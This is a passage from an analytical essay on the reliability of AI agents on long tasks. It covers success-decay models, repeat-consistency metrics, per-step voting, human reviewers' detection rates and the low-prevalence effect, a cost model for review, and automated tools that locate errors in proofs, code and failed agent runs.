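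The table applies the three formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Success rate | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Hilton's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | Under 1 second | 36 seconds |

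The curves have to agree at 50%. In this example, the longest horizon is about twice the shortest at 80% and 17 times the shortest at 99%. When Ord compared Hamilton's Weibull fit with METR's two-number curve, the Weibull's 99% horizon was one-twentieth of METR's. METR's curve fitted slightly better, but Ord thought the Weibull more plausible in advance, and he concluded that nobody knows which is right. The choice can matter less for long tasks. The Weibull and Hilton's model both give this agent about a 20% chance of completing a 40-hour task, though a constant rate gives 6%.

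A buyer who needs 99% reliability therefore can't work out a safe task length from a published 50% horizon. The formulas also extrapolate far beyond what the data can support, as in the last row's figure of less than a second.

A *k* below 1 also does not prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. An agent might have a constant half-life of 30 minutes on hard tasks and four hours on easy ones, and a test might contain equal numbers of both at every length. The agent would then complete 55% of the one-hour tasks and 25% of the four-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate that gave 55% at one hour would give only 9% at four hours. The hazard rate appears to fall, although it is constant within every task, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy group. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and Hamilton's fits do not rule it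 out.

All these curves show how success varies with task length, but none shows when the first mistake in a run happened. So a falling hazard rate in METR's data doesn't contradict the running-total experiment, where step accuracy fell over time. The steps in that experiment were equally hard, unlike those in real tasks. Real agents may also make many of their worst mistakes at the start, for example by misreading the instructions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks.

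### A claim that reliability falls even faster

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that as tasks get longer, success falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. They gave ten openly available models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two kinds of agent software, yielding 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler software, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks that would take a person up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on those taking 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on those taking 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

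Khanal and colleagues predict a model's success rate on long tasks by raising its success rate on short tasks to the fourth power, as if a long task were four short ones in a row. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts a 33% success rate, but the model completed 22% of the long tasks. They cite this shortfall, and another for Mistral Nemo on medium tasks, as support for their claim.

The full results suggest the opposite. Raising the average short-task success rate to the fourth power predicts 34% success on long tasks, but the models achieved 50.5%. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the models differ, and the average of their fourth powers is higher than the fourth power of their average. Applying the rule to each model separately and then averaging gives 46%, which is still lower than the actual result. Eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better than the rule predicts.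 On medium tasks, where the rule squares the short-task rate, the average prediction is 62%, slightly above the actual 60%. Success rose slightly from long tasks to very long ones, which is hard to reconcile with ever faster decay.

Khanal and colleagues also argue mathematically that linked errors make flawless runs rarer. But when the error rate is fixed, positive links between errors make flawless runs more common, just as they do for legal memos.

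The longer tasks may have been harder from the beginning, which would be a simpler explanation for another piece of their evidence. The share of runs in which GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. They interpret this as a sign that agents persist in their errors, but an agent that fails on the first part has not yet built much on an earlier mistake.

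Their results are more useful for showing that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of an agent's work. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. From short to very long tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for documents. Results on short tasks are also a risky basis for choosing a model. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on short tasks, at 94.9%, but came fourth on very long ones, at 66.7%.

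### Succeeding every time

Evaluators use *pass^k*, the probability that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed, to measure how reliably an agent can repeat a success. A success rate averaged over many tasks does not show this. Pass^k is easy to confuse with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If every task has the same success rate *p* and the attempts are independent, pass^k is *pᵏ*.

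Tasks usually differ in difficulty, which makes pass^k higher than it would be if they were all equally hard. Khanal and colleagues cite a result from τ-bench in which GPT-4o, now an old model, had a 61% success rate on retail tasks. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on 2% of them. The actual figure was 25%, so there must have been a group of tasks on which it nearly always succeeded.

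Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, which gives an agent that always fails the same score as one that always succeeds. The table compares three imaginary agents.

| | Fails every task every time | Always completes half the tasks, never the rest | Has a 50% chance on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in 8 attempts (pass@8) | 0% | 50% | 99.6% |
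| All 8 attempts succeed (pass^8) | 0% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Consistency | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agents in the last two columns have the same average but suit different jobs. A company that knew which tasks were safe could let the agent in the middle column work unattended on them. The agent on the right would suit a user who can run it several times and recognise a good result, provided the failed attempts do no lasting harm.

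Consistency also looks better than it is when there are few attempts. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would average a consistency score of 0.2, because five attempts can't split evenly and are often lopsided by luck. Even so, all 15 models they tested were only modestly consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In repeated runs, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. That variation is often harmless, but it would matter a great deal if one run backed up a database before deleting records and another backed it up afterwards.

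### Voting on every step

Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing long tasks into short ones and suggest that this would bring the success rate close to the rate on short tasks, but that doesn't follow if every part has to succeed. DeepSeek V3 completed 92.9% of short tasks, so it would complete four in a row about 74% of the time, which is less than its 79.8% on very long tasks. Dividing a task helps if something can catch a failed part and repeat it before the next part begins.

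*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an extreme case, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At one error per 1,000 moves, a single attempt has essentially no chance of finishing without a mistake.

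The researchers, most of them at the technology company Cognizant, gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier history. The system collected several answers for every move and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, there is only one wrong alternative, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, then

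P(right move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, a two-vote lead gives a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle without a mistake, and a three-vote lead gives a 99.9% chance. The system made no errors in more than a million moves. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only slightly more votes per step.

The formula assumes that separate votes don't share mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues found that the model repeatedly erred on some positions, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. They reduced this problem by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair them. The error rate rose to about 10% for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens, since such a long answer about a simple move usually reflects muddled reasoning.

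Voting helped far less in the running-total experiment. Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote at each turn among several answers from a Gemma3 model, which barely improved the results. The model had to give each answer without reasoning, and from the same conversation, including any earlier mistakes. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, adding votes only makes that answer more likely to win.

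The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan, and a short ordinary program could have solved the puzzle. Every step was small enough for the right answer to be the most common one, and software could count the votes because correct answers were identical. Two good paragraphs of a memo, or two good changes to a program, will almost never match word for word, so they need another method of comparison, such as a set of tests or a judge that can recognise when two versions mean the same thing. These methods can make mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from a version that also votes on how to divide a problem, but they tested it on multiplying large numbers, where answers are again easy to compare.

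The timing of the vote also matters. In the puzzle, a proposed move had no effect until the system accepted it, so a wrong proposal wasted only a little computing time. The company with the duplicate customers could do the same by having several calls vote on whether two records belong to the same person before the agent merges or deletes anything. But the calls may all give the same wrong answer if they see only the two matching names, so they would also need the customers' addresses or dates of birth.

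## What human reviewers catch and what review costs

Correcting the wrong end date in the deal memo is quick, but finding it takes longer because a reviewer has to check every claim. A flawless memo takes as much work to review as a flawed one, and may take more, because a reviewer can send a memo back after finding one fatal defect but has to check every claim before approving it.

Most spending on review goes to checking memos that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose a review takes 30 minutes, one memo in five has a fatal defect, and the reviewer finds 60% of those defects. The company then pays for 250 minutes of review for each defect found. If a better system cuts the share of flawed memos to one in 50, the figure rises to 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours.

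People tend to repeat their mistakes, so a reviewer who finds one in a memo written by a person can sometimes guess where to look for others. AI errors can be less regular. In *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing*, Arana-Catania and Jefferies (2026) had AI models catalogue 87 old dissertations for Oxford's Bodleian Libraries. For one dissertation, GPT-4.1 gave the correct date, 1759, in two file formats and 1770 in a third. It also gave a height of 22 cm, although the scans contained no scale. Its links to library records had the right form but were fictitious or pointed to the wrong entry. These errors varied from record to record, so finding one gave the cataloguers little idea where to look for the next.

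### How many defects inspectors find

The *detection rate* is the probability that a reviewer finds a defect that is present. An *escape* is a defect that passes review and reaches use.

Software engineers have the longest record of measuring what reviewers catch and how much work review takes. Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described the method IBM used. About four people studied the material separately and then met. One member explained the design or code piece by piece while the others looked for errors, and a moderator, preferably from another project, wrote them down. The team did not search for solutions, because Fagan thought a team worked best with a single aim. He advised stopping after two hours, when most teams began to find fewer errors. For systems programming, one inspection took 90 to 100 person-hours from the first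 briefing to the final check of the repairs.

Inspections of one program at the insurer Aetna caught 82% of the errors ever found in it. Unit tests caught the rest, and no more turned up in six months of use. That is among the best results on record, and it took three to five people.

People working alone do worse. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, puts the detection rate for a single code inspector at 20% to 40%.

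Panko reports that reviewers found an average of 60% of the errors across nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Some errors were much harder to find than others. In one of these experiments, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found the three hardest, fewer than 60% found even the simplest, and nobody found all 14. Omissions are particularly hard to detect because the reader sees nothing wrong on the page. In another experiment, people who knew spreadsheets well finished sooner but found no more errors.

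Researchers usually plant the errors in such experiments, which might make them unnaturally hard or easy to find. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) used errors that people had made by accident, and its inspectors did not know whether their spreadsheet contained any. The inspectors found 54 of the 97 errors (56%), close to the rate for planted errors. They found 69% of the slips in carrying out a correct plan, but only 48% of the mistakes in the plan itself.

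A detection rate also requires a count of all the defects, which nobody has for real work. Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025), in *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, asked four experienced inspectors to look for usability problems in 16 screenshots of a medical program. Together the inspectors found 72 problems. Each found 22% to 47% of them and took 35 to 170 minutes. At least 45 of the 72 were each found by only one inspector, which suggests that more remained. Two AI models then raised the known total to 127, which lowers the individual rates to between 13% and 27%.

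Inspectors who spent more time did not reliably find more defects. One found 30 in 170 minutes, while another found 34 in 95 minutes. Usability is partly a matter of taste, so inspectors of a contract summary would probably agree more often. But a company that counts only the errors its reviewers noticed will still overestimate the share they catch, because its total leaves out the errors they all missed.

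### Rare defects are easier to miss

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to it, and researchers have found it difficult to reduce.

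If reviewers of AI work behave the same way, they become more likely to miss each remaining defect as the system improves. At Wolfe's miss rates, reviewers checking 1,000 memos would miss 35 defects if 500 memos were flawed, and three if ten were flawed. If they had stayed as alert as before, they would miss fewer than one of those ten on average. The better system is still much safer overall, but missed defects fall only about twelvefold when total defects fall fiftyfold.

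The rarity of each kind of defect matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees misspelt names every day and a wrong termination date once a year may likewise be more likely to miss the date.

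Reviewers miss rare defects partly because their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) based the conclusion in their title on an experiment with 60 people. Reviewers' expectations also contribute. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. The students knew in advance how common cancerous cells would be. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones.

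When Epping and colleagues combined seven students' answers by majority vote, the miss rate at 10% prevalence went up. If the typical reviewer is more likely to miss a target than to see it, adding reviewers makes it more likely that the majority will outvote the few who saw it. A company that wants a second reviewer to help should act on any objection either reviewer raises, and accept more false alarms.

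There are some partial remedies. In a field experiment on a platform for labelling medical images, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the real work but varied their share among the practice images that came with feedback. Raising that share to 50% reduced misses, as did asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the platform. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested adding trials with known targets and telling people how they had done. This helped mainly with the kinds of target that appeared in those trials.

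A company could do the same by planting errors in some memos, telling reviewers which ones they missed, and removing the errors before anyone used the memos. It would need to vary the errors, because practice with wrong dates might not help reviewers much in noticing an invented clause.

These experiments used pictures, which people usually judge at a glance. Someone who compares 60 claims with a contract one by one has fewer chances to miss a rare error than someone who scans a page for anything odd. How strongly the effect applies to AI-written documents is uncertain, because most experiments with AI work have used outputs in which errors are common.

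### Reviewing work from an AI

Companies already depend on this kind of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the MAP study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

The largest experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants rejected 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when spotting the error required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

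The 77% result is the closest comparison for the deal memo, whose date was also plausible but wrong. It is probably too high for the memo, because each participant had one claim to check and the source table was on the same screen.

Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, to see whether an early impression of the AI would last. This made no meaningful difference to the next seven answers. The result is only weak evidence against the low-prevalence effect, because errors were common even in the more accurate version of the AI, which was wrong in four cases out of ten.

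Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics rejected more correct ones but were more accurate overall. The chance of a bonus did not help. When participants had to type in the correct figure after rejecting one, they rejected fewer, which supports Fagan's rule of separating the search for errors from their repair. But they also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy did not suffer.

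Code is harder to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks and an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

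People who rated themselves beginners at programming resolved 17% of the silent defects, while those who rated themselves advanced resolved 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. When they caught it, they also spent more of their time without typing, which fits careful reading better than repeated runs of the same basic test. A manager who judges a review by how much the reviewer clicks could reward the wrong behaviour.

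Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect, but they had some sense of how thoroughly they had checked. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. A company may therefore learn more from asking reviewers how carefully they checked a memo, compared with usual, than from asking whether the memo is correct.

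Participants caught half of the silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Chance probably explains part of the drop, because the 11 cases came from only six people. Alertness that fades soon after a failure could also contribute, but is unlikely to explain the low rate alone, because participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round (there were two rounds of tasks).

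Reviewers can also trust the AI too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own judgement. Yet they also put in less effort when the AI seemed confident. Reviewers like these could overrule correct claims in a memo and barely read false ones.

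### How much time people lose

The best-known measurement of the total time tasks take with AI, including review, is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work, so review explains only part of the slowdown.

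METR began a second trial later that year with newer tools. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but both margins of error included a slowdown. METR considers the new figures unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and left them out of the trial, which probably made AI look less helpful than it was.

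Neither trial measured the losses from defects found after the work was finished. Some surveys ask people who receive poor work about these losses. In 2025, BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and researchers from Stanford surveyed 1,150 US employees. Forty percent said that in the past month they had received AI-generated work that looked good but lacked substance, and they estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. Such estimates deserve little weight, because BetterUp has a commercial interest in workplace problems and METR's developers misjudged the effect of AI on their own time by about 39 percentage points.

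### When using the AI pays

A simple model brings these costs together. Suppose an output has at most one fatal defect. The expected gain from using the AI, in minutes, is

Gain = W − R − qdF − q(1 − d)L,

where *W* is the work the AI saves, *R* is the time for review, *q* is the chance of a fatal defect, *d* is the detection rate, *F* is the time to repair a defect once someone has found it, and *L* is the loss from an escape.

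For the deal memo, let the AI save two hours, review take 30 minutes and a repair take 20, including any figures that depend on the faulty claim. If only the 12 dates, parties and sums can ruin the memo, the formula for independent errors gives a failure rate of 18%, so 0.2 is a reasonable value for *q*. With a detection rate of 0.6 and a loss equivalent to 1,000 minutes,

Gain = 120 − 30 − 2.4 − 80 = 7.6 minutes.

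If an escape costs 1,200 minutes instead, the company loses 8.4 minutes per memo. The break-even point is a loss of 1,095 minutes.

The repair term is tiny. Nearly everything depends on how often defects occur, how many escape and what an escape costs.

| Case | R | q | d | L | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal memo | 30 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 7.6 |
| The same memo without review | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1,000 | −80 |
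| Defects as hard to spot as the silent ones in code | 30 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1,000 | −31.6 |
| Better AI, equally alert reviewer | 30 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 69.4 |
| Better AI, less alert reviewer | 30 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 54.7 |
| Program with thorough tests | 5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 80.5 |
| Brainstorm of firms to buy | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 105 |

(*W* is 120 minutes and *F* is 20 in every row. The values are illustrative, apart from the detection rate of 0.4, which is close to the 39% that Dissanayake and colleagues measured.)

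The last two rows show when a strict score understates how useful a system is. Both systems produce a fatal defect half the time, so their whole-output pass rate is 50%, compared with 80% for the memo system. They are still far more useful to their users than the memo system, because tests find the program's faults with little effort and a poor suggestion in a brainstorm does little harm.

An average score can err in the other direction by overstating reliability. The memo system gets 98.3% of claims right, and that figure stays the same whether a fatal defect that reviewers miss loses the company 30 minutes or 1,200, and whether reviewers catch 40% of fatal defects or 95%. If every false claim were fatal, 64% of memos would have at least one fatal defect. Even counting only one defect in each of these, the company would lose almost three hours per memo.

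In this model, review is worthwhile if *R* is less than *qd*(*L* − *F*), the average time it saves. For the deal memo, that is 118 minutes, nearly four times as long as the review takes. If *q* falls to 0.02, the same review saves only 12 minutes on average, which is less than the time it takes. A company might then sensibly stop reviewing every memo, provided its estimate of *q* is right. Checking a few memos in full would at least give some warning if the system got worse.

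Reports from software projects often give much higher returns on review. Fagan estimated that repairs cost 10 to 100 times less early in a project than in its second half. *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks* reports that repairs at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory cost 10 to 34 times less during inspection than during formal testing. At Shell, Doolan calculated in *Experience with Fagan's Inspection Method* that each hour of inspection saved 30 hours. These teams inspected material with many errors. An hour spent on material with a tenth as many errors would return roughly a tenth as much, or less if the inspectors' attention drifted.

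The loss *L* is the hardest value to estimate. A board that pays for two extra years of revenue could lose far more than the value of 1,000 minutes of work. If the loss were 100,000 minutes, about a working year, the reviewer would have to catch 99.6% of fatal defects for the company to break even. The detection rates in the experiments were all far lower. For such a memo, the company would do better to have someone extract the contract's dates independently, or to delay signing until the seller has confirmed them in writing.

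The model assumes that a person would have written a flawless memo, which makes the AI look worse than it is. Panko puts human error rates at 1% to 5% for simple steps such as writing a formula. If 5% of the company's human-written memos contained a fatal defect that nobody caught, avoiding that risk would add 50 minutes to the gain from using the AI. A fair comparison should therefore include the escape rates of both methods.

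### Knowing where a system is reliable

In the model so far, every memo carries the same risk of a fatal error. Suppose instead that half the contracts are standard and half are unusual, and that the AI makes a fatal error in 2% of memos on the standard ones and 38% of memos on the unusual ones. The average error rate is still 20%, and a company that uses the AI for every memo still gains an average of 7.6 minutes per memo. But the AI saves 82 minutes on each standard contract and loses 67 on each unusual one. If the company can tell them apart and writes the unusual memos itself, its average gain rises to 41 minutes. If it also stops reviewing the standard memos, the gain rises to 50.

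*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) builds an economic theory on this point. In the model, an AI has the right answers at scattered points and interpolates between them, so its error is largest in the middle of a wide gap. Users know roughly how good the system is on average but cannot see where the gaps are.

Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. Someone who considers 6 metres the limit would be right to stay off. If the builder doubled the number of supports, every span would be half as long, but people would still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. In the same way, a larger AI model can be better everywhere and remain just as uneven.

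The comparison applies to a benchmark only if it weights the short and long spans equally. A benchmark with tasks drawn from users' real work would already include the extra exposure to weak areas. Either way, people who can see the gaps can benefit from a system that would be a bad choice for anyone using it blindly. Gans concludes that information about local reliability is most valuable before a system is good enough to use blindly.

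It is less clear that people learn this from experience. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five wrong, either all among the simplest diagrams or all among the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

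Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. Even the number of errors had only a weak effect. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration should have bid up to 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, which may have made them cautious. The averages also don't show whether people bid less for the kinds of diagram the tool had got wrong, which is the skill that matters in Gans's theory.

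A system could need less human review if its failures are easier for people to locate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test called READY, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 30 minutes per review, that difference would add 48 hours of review for every 1,000 tasks.

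## Software that tries to locate the defect

Review would take less time if software could show people where to look. The software has to determine whether an output contains a defect and, if so, where. Locating the defect is the harder part. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five AI models reviewed flawed claims. One of the researchers read 100 of the reviews and found that all of them raised some concern, but only 44 named the real flaw.

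### Why most flags are false

Suppose a tool checks 50-page reports page by page, catching 90% of defects and wrongly flagging 5% of sound pages. If one page in a report has a defect, the tool averages 0.9 true flags and 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 false ones, so only about one flag in four is correct. If only one report in five has a defect, about one flag in 15 is correct across all reports.

Catching more defects would hardly change this. Even if a tool caught every defect, only 29% of its flags on the report with one defect would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% of sound pages to 1.8%.

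The tool can still save a lot of work. Someone who reads only the flagged pages reads three or four instead of 50, and the defect is among them nine times out of ten. But the tool can't help decide which reports can skip review, because it would flag at least one page in 92% of flawless reports.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) measured the same problem in a monitor that flags whole agent runs. With the monitor set to flag 10% of successful runs, 25% of its flags are correct if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are correct if 1% fail. These figures imply that it catches about 63% of failures. The paper recommends using such a monitor to decide which runs people review first, not to replace human review.

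### Running a check or reading the work

Some software checks an output by testing a program, recalculating the totals in a table, looking up a citation or running a proof through a proof checker. A failed check of this kind points to something specific that a person can reproduce, but each check covers only one kind of fault. Recalculating the totals in the deal memo wouldn't reveal the wrong end date, because a forecast built on the wrong date still adds up.

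An AI judge instead reads the output and can comment on anything in it, but the defects it can find depend heavily on what else it is given. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge flagged a faulty answer only when it was also given three passages from the source material. A judge of the deal memo needs the contract. A judge given only a translation can detect a clumsy phrase, but it can't tell when a fluent sentence reverses the meaning of the original.

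When software judges an agent's work, the missing evidence is often the final state of the system the agent acted on. Naagarajan and Streif asked an AI judge whether 660 customer-service runs had succeeded. Success depended on the final contents of a database, and a failed run could end with the same polite message as a successful one. The judge called 99% of the runs failures and was right about 90% of the time, because 596 of them had failed. But its confidence was no better than chance at ranking failed runs above successful ones.

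Their own monitor did better by using the agent's *activations*, the numbers inside the model as it chooses its next action. It compared them with activations from runs known to have succeeded. Given one failed and one successful run, the monitor ranked the failed one as more suspicious 79% of the time, while using transcript length alone did so 64% of the time.

A judge can also run checks itself. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports on a system that sorts failed software tasks by cause. When it used GPT-5.2 Codex and could run code and tests, it agreed with people at a kappa of 0.83, close to the 0.93 that people reached with each other. Running code did not help every model.

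### The first wrong step in a proof

Much of the research on locating errors in mathematics starts from ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 worked solutions to problems ranging from school exercises to Olympiad level. According to *NCV* (2025), several experts marked the solutions, and the software has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends the task to science and logic and also requires only the first error. It is hard to decide whether a step that relies on an earlier mistake is itself wrong.

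The usual score is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a checker that approves everything gets zero.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from recent competition problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The best checker, GPT-5, scored 89.5 at telling whether a solution contained any error but 69.7 at identifying the first error. A specialised reward model that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

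The weaker checkers failed mainly by approving almost every step. Llama 3.3 70B's published scores imply that it approved about 98% of the sound solutions and found the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones.

Finding the first error is harder than judging a single step because the checker must also judge every earlier step correctly. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1% of steps correctly in a set of 100 short artificial solutions, but it found the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of the solutions.

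Proof checkers can help a model find errors in proofs. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 350 Olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory. A verdict counted as right only if it also identified the faulty step in any proof that had one. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.3% of the proofs by reading alone, and on 81.4% when checks in the proof language Lean were added. On 200 university-level problems, the checks raised accuracy from 75.0% to 84.5%.

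Lean checks only the formal statement it receives, so some doubt remains. If a proof derives *b* from *a* and then *c* from *b*, Lean may prove *c* from *a* in a different way and miss a broken step in between. The translation into Lean can also drop a condition, so that Lean proves a different claim. The researchers therefore split each proof into small steps and count a result from Lean only if a separate check finds that the translation kept the meaning. That check is a judgement about language, so it can go wrong in the same ways as other reading.

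### Bugs in code and errors in documents

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had AI models look for 150 errors planted in ten pieces of Python code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 pieces in Korean, then planted five errors in each.

On the code, Claude found 37% of the errors when it reviewed the work in a new session, and 47% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.4 found 40% of the errors, and 36% of its flags were correct. These detection rates are near the top of the 20% to 40% range that Panko gives for a single human code inspector, though his figures come from different errors. Across all 30 works, both models found about half of the factual errors but only about a fifth of the missing functions.

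The share of correct flags may be too low, because Song counted a flag as false if it pointed to a real defect that nobody had planted. The detection rates are also uncertain, because a program matched the flags to the planted errors and Song did not check the matches by hand.

In about 7% of the false flags, a model from another company marked a real tool or feature as nonexistent, probably because the model's training data did not cover it. The models' severity ratings were only a rough guide to which flags to check first. Models from other companies rated 70% of their correct flags as major or critical, but also 55% of their false ones.

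### The step that ruined an agent's run

Researchers call the search for the responsible step in a failed run *failure attribution*. Much of their work uses Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Naagarajan and Streif report that the dataset's creators identified the exact step in 25.5% of the shorter runs and 8.8% of the longer ones. Always naming the last step would have been right in 12% of the longer runs.

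Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models identified the exact step where the error occurred in 43% to 52% of the shorter runs, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the longer ones, which average 29. The percentages for the longer runs are consistent with a sample of 28, which would put the best and worst models four runs apart.

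A structured search can improve on a single prompt. In one Who&When run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used information from earlier ones, then to trace the links between suspicious steps. In this run, the method correctly identified step 16. The table shows the results on all 184 runs with one model, GLM-5.2.

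| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt containing the whole run | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Binary search | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| ErrorProbe, an earlier structured method | 43.5% | 51.6% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

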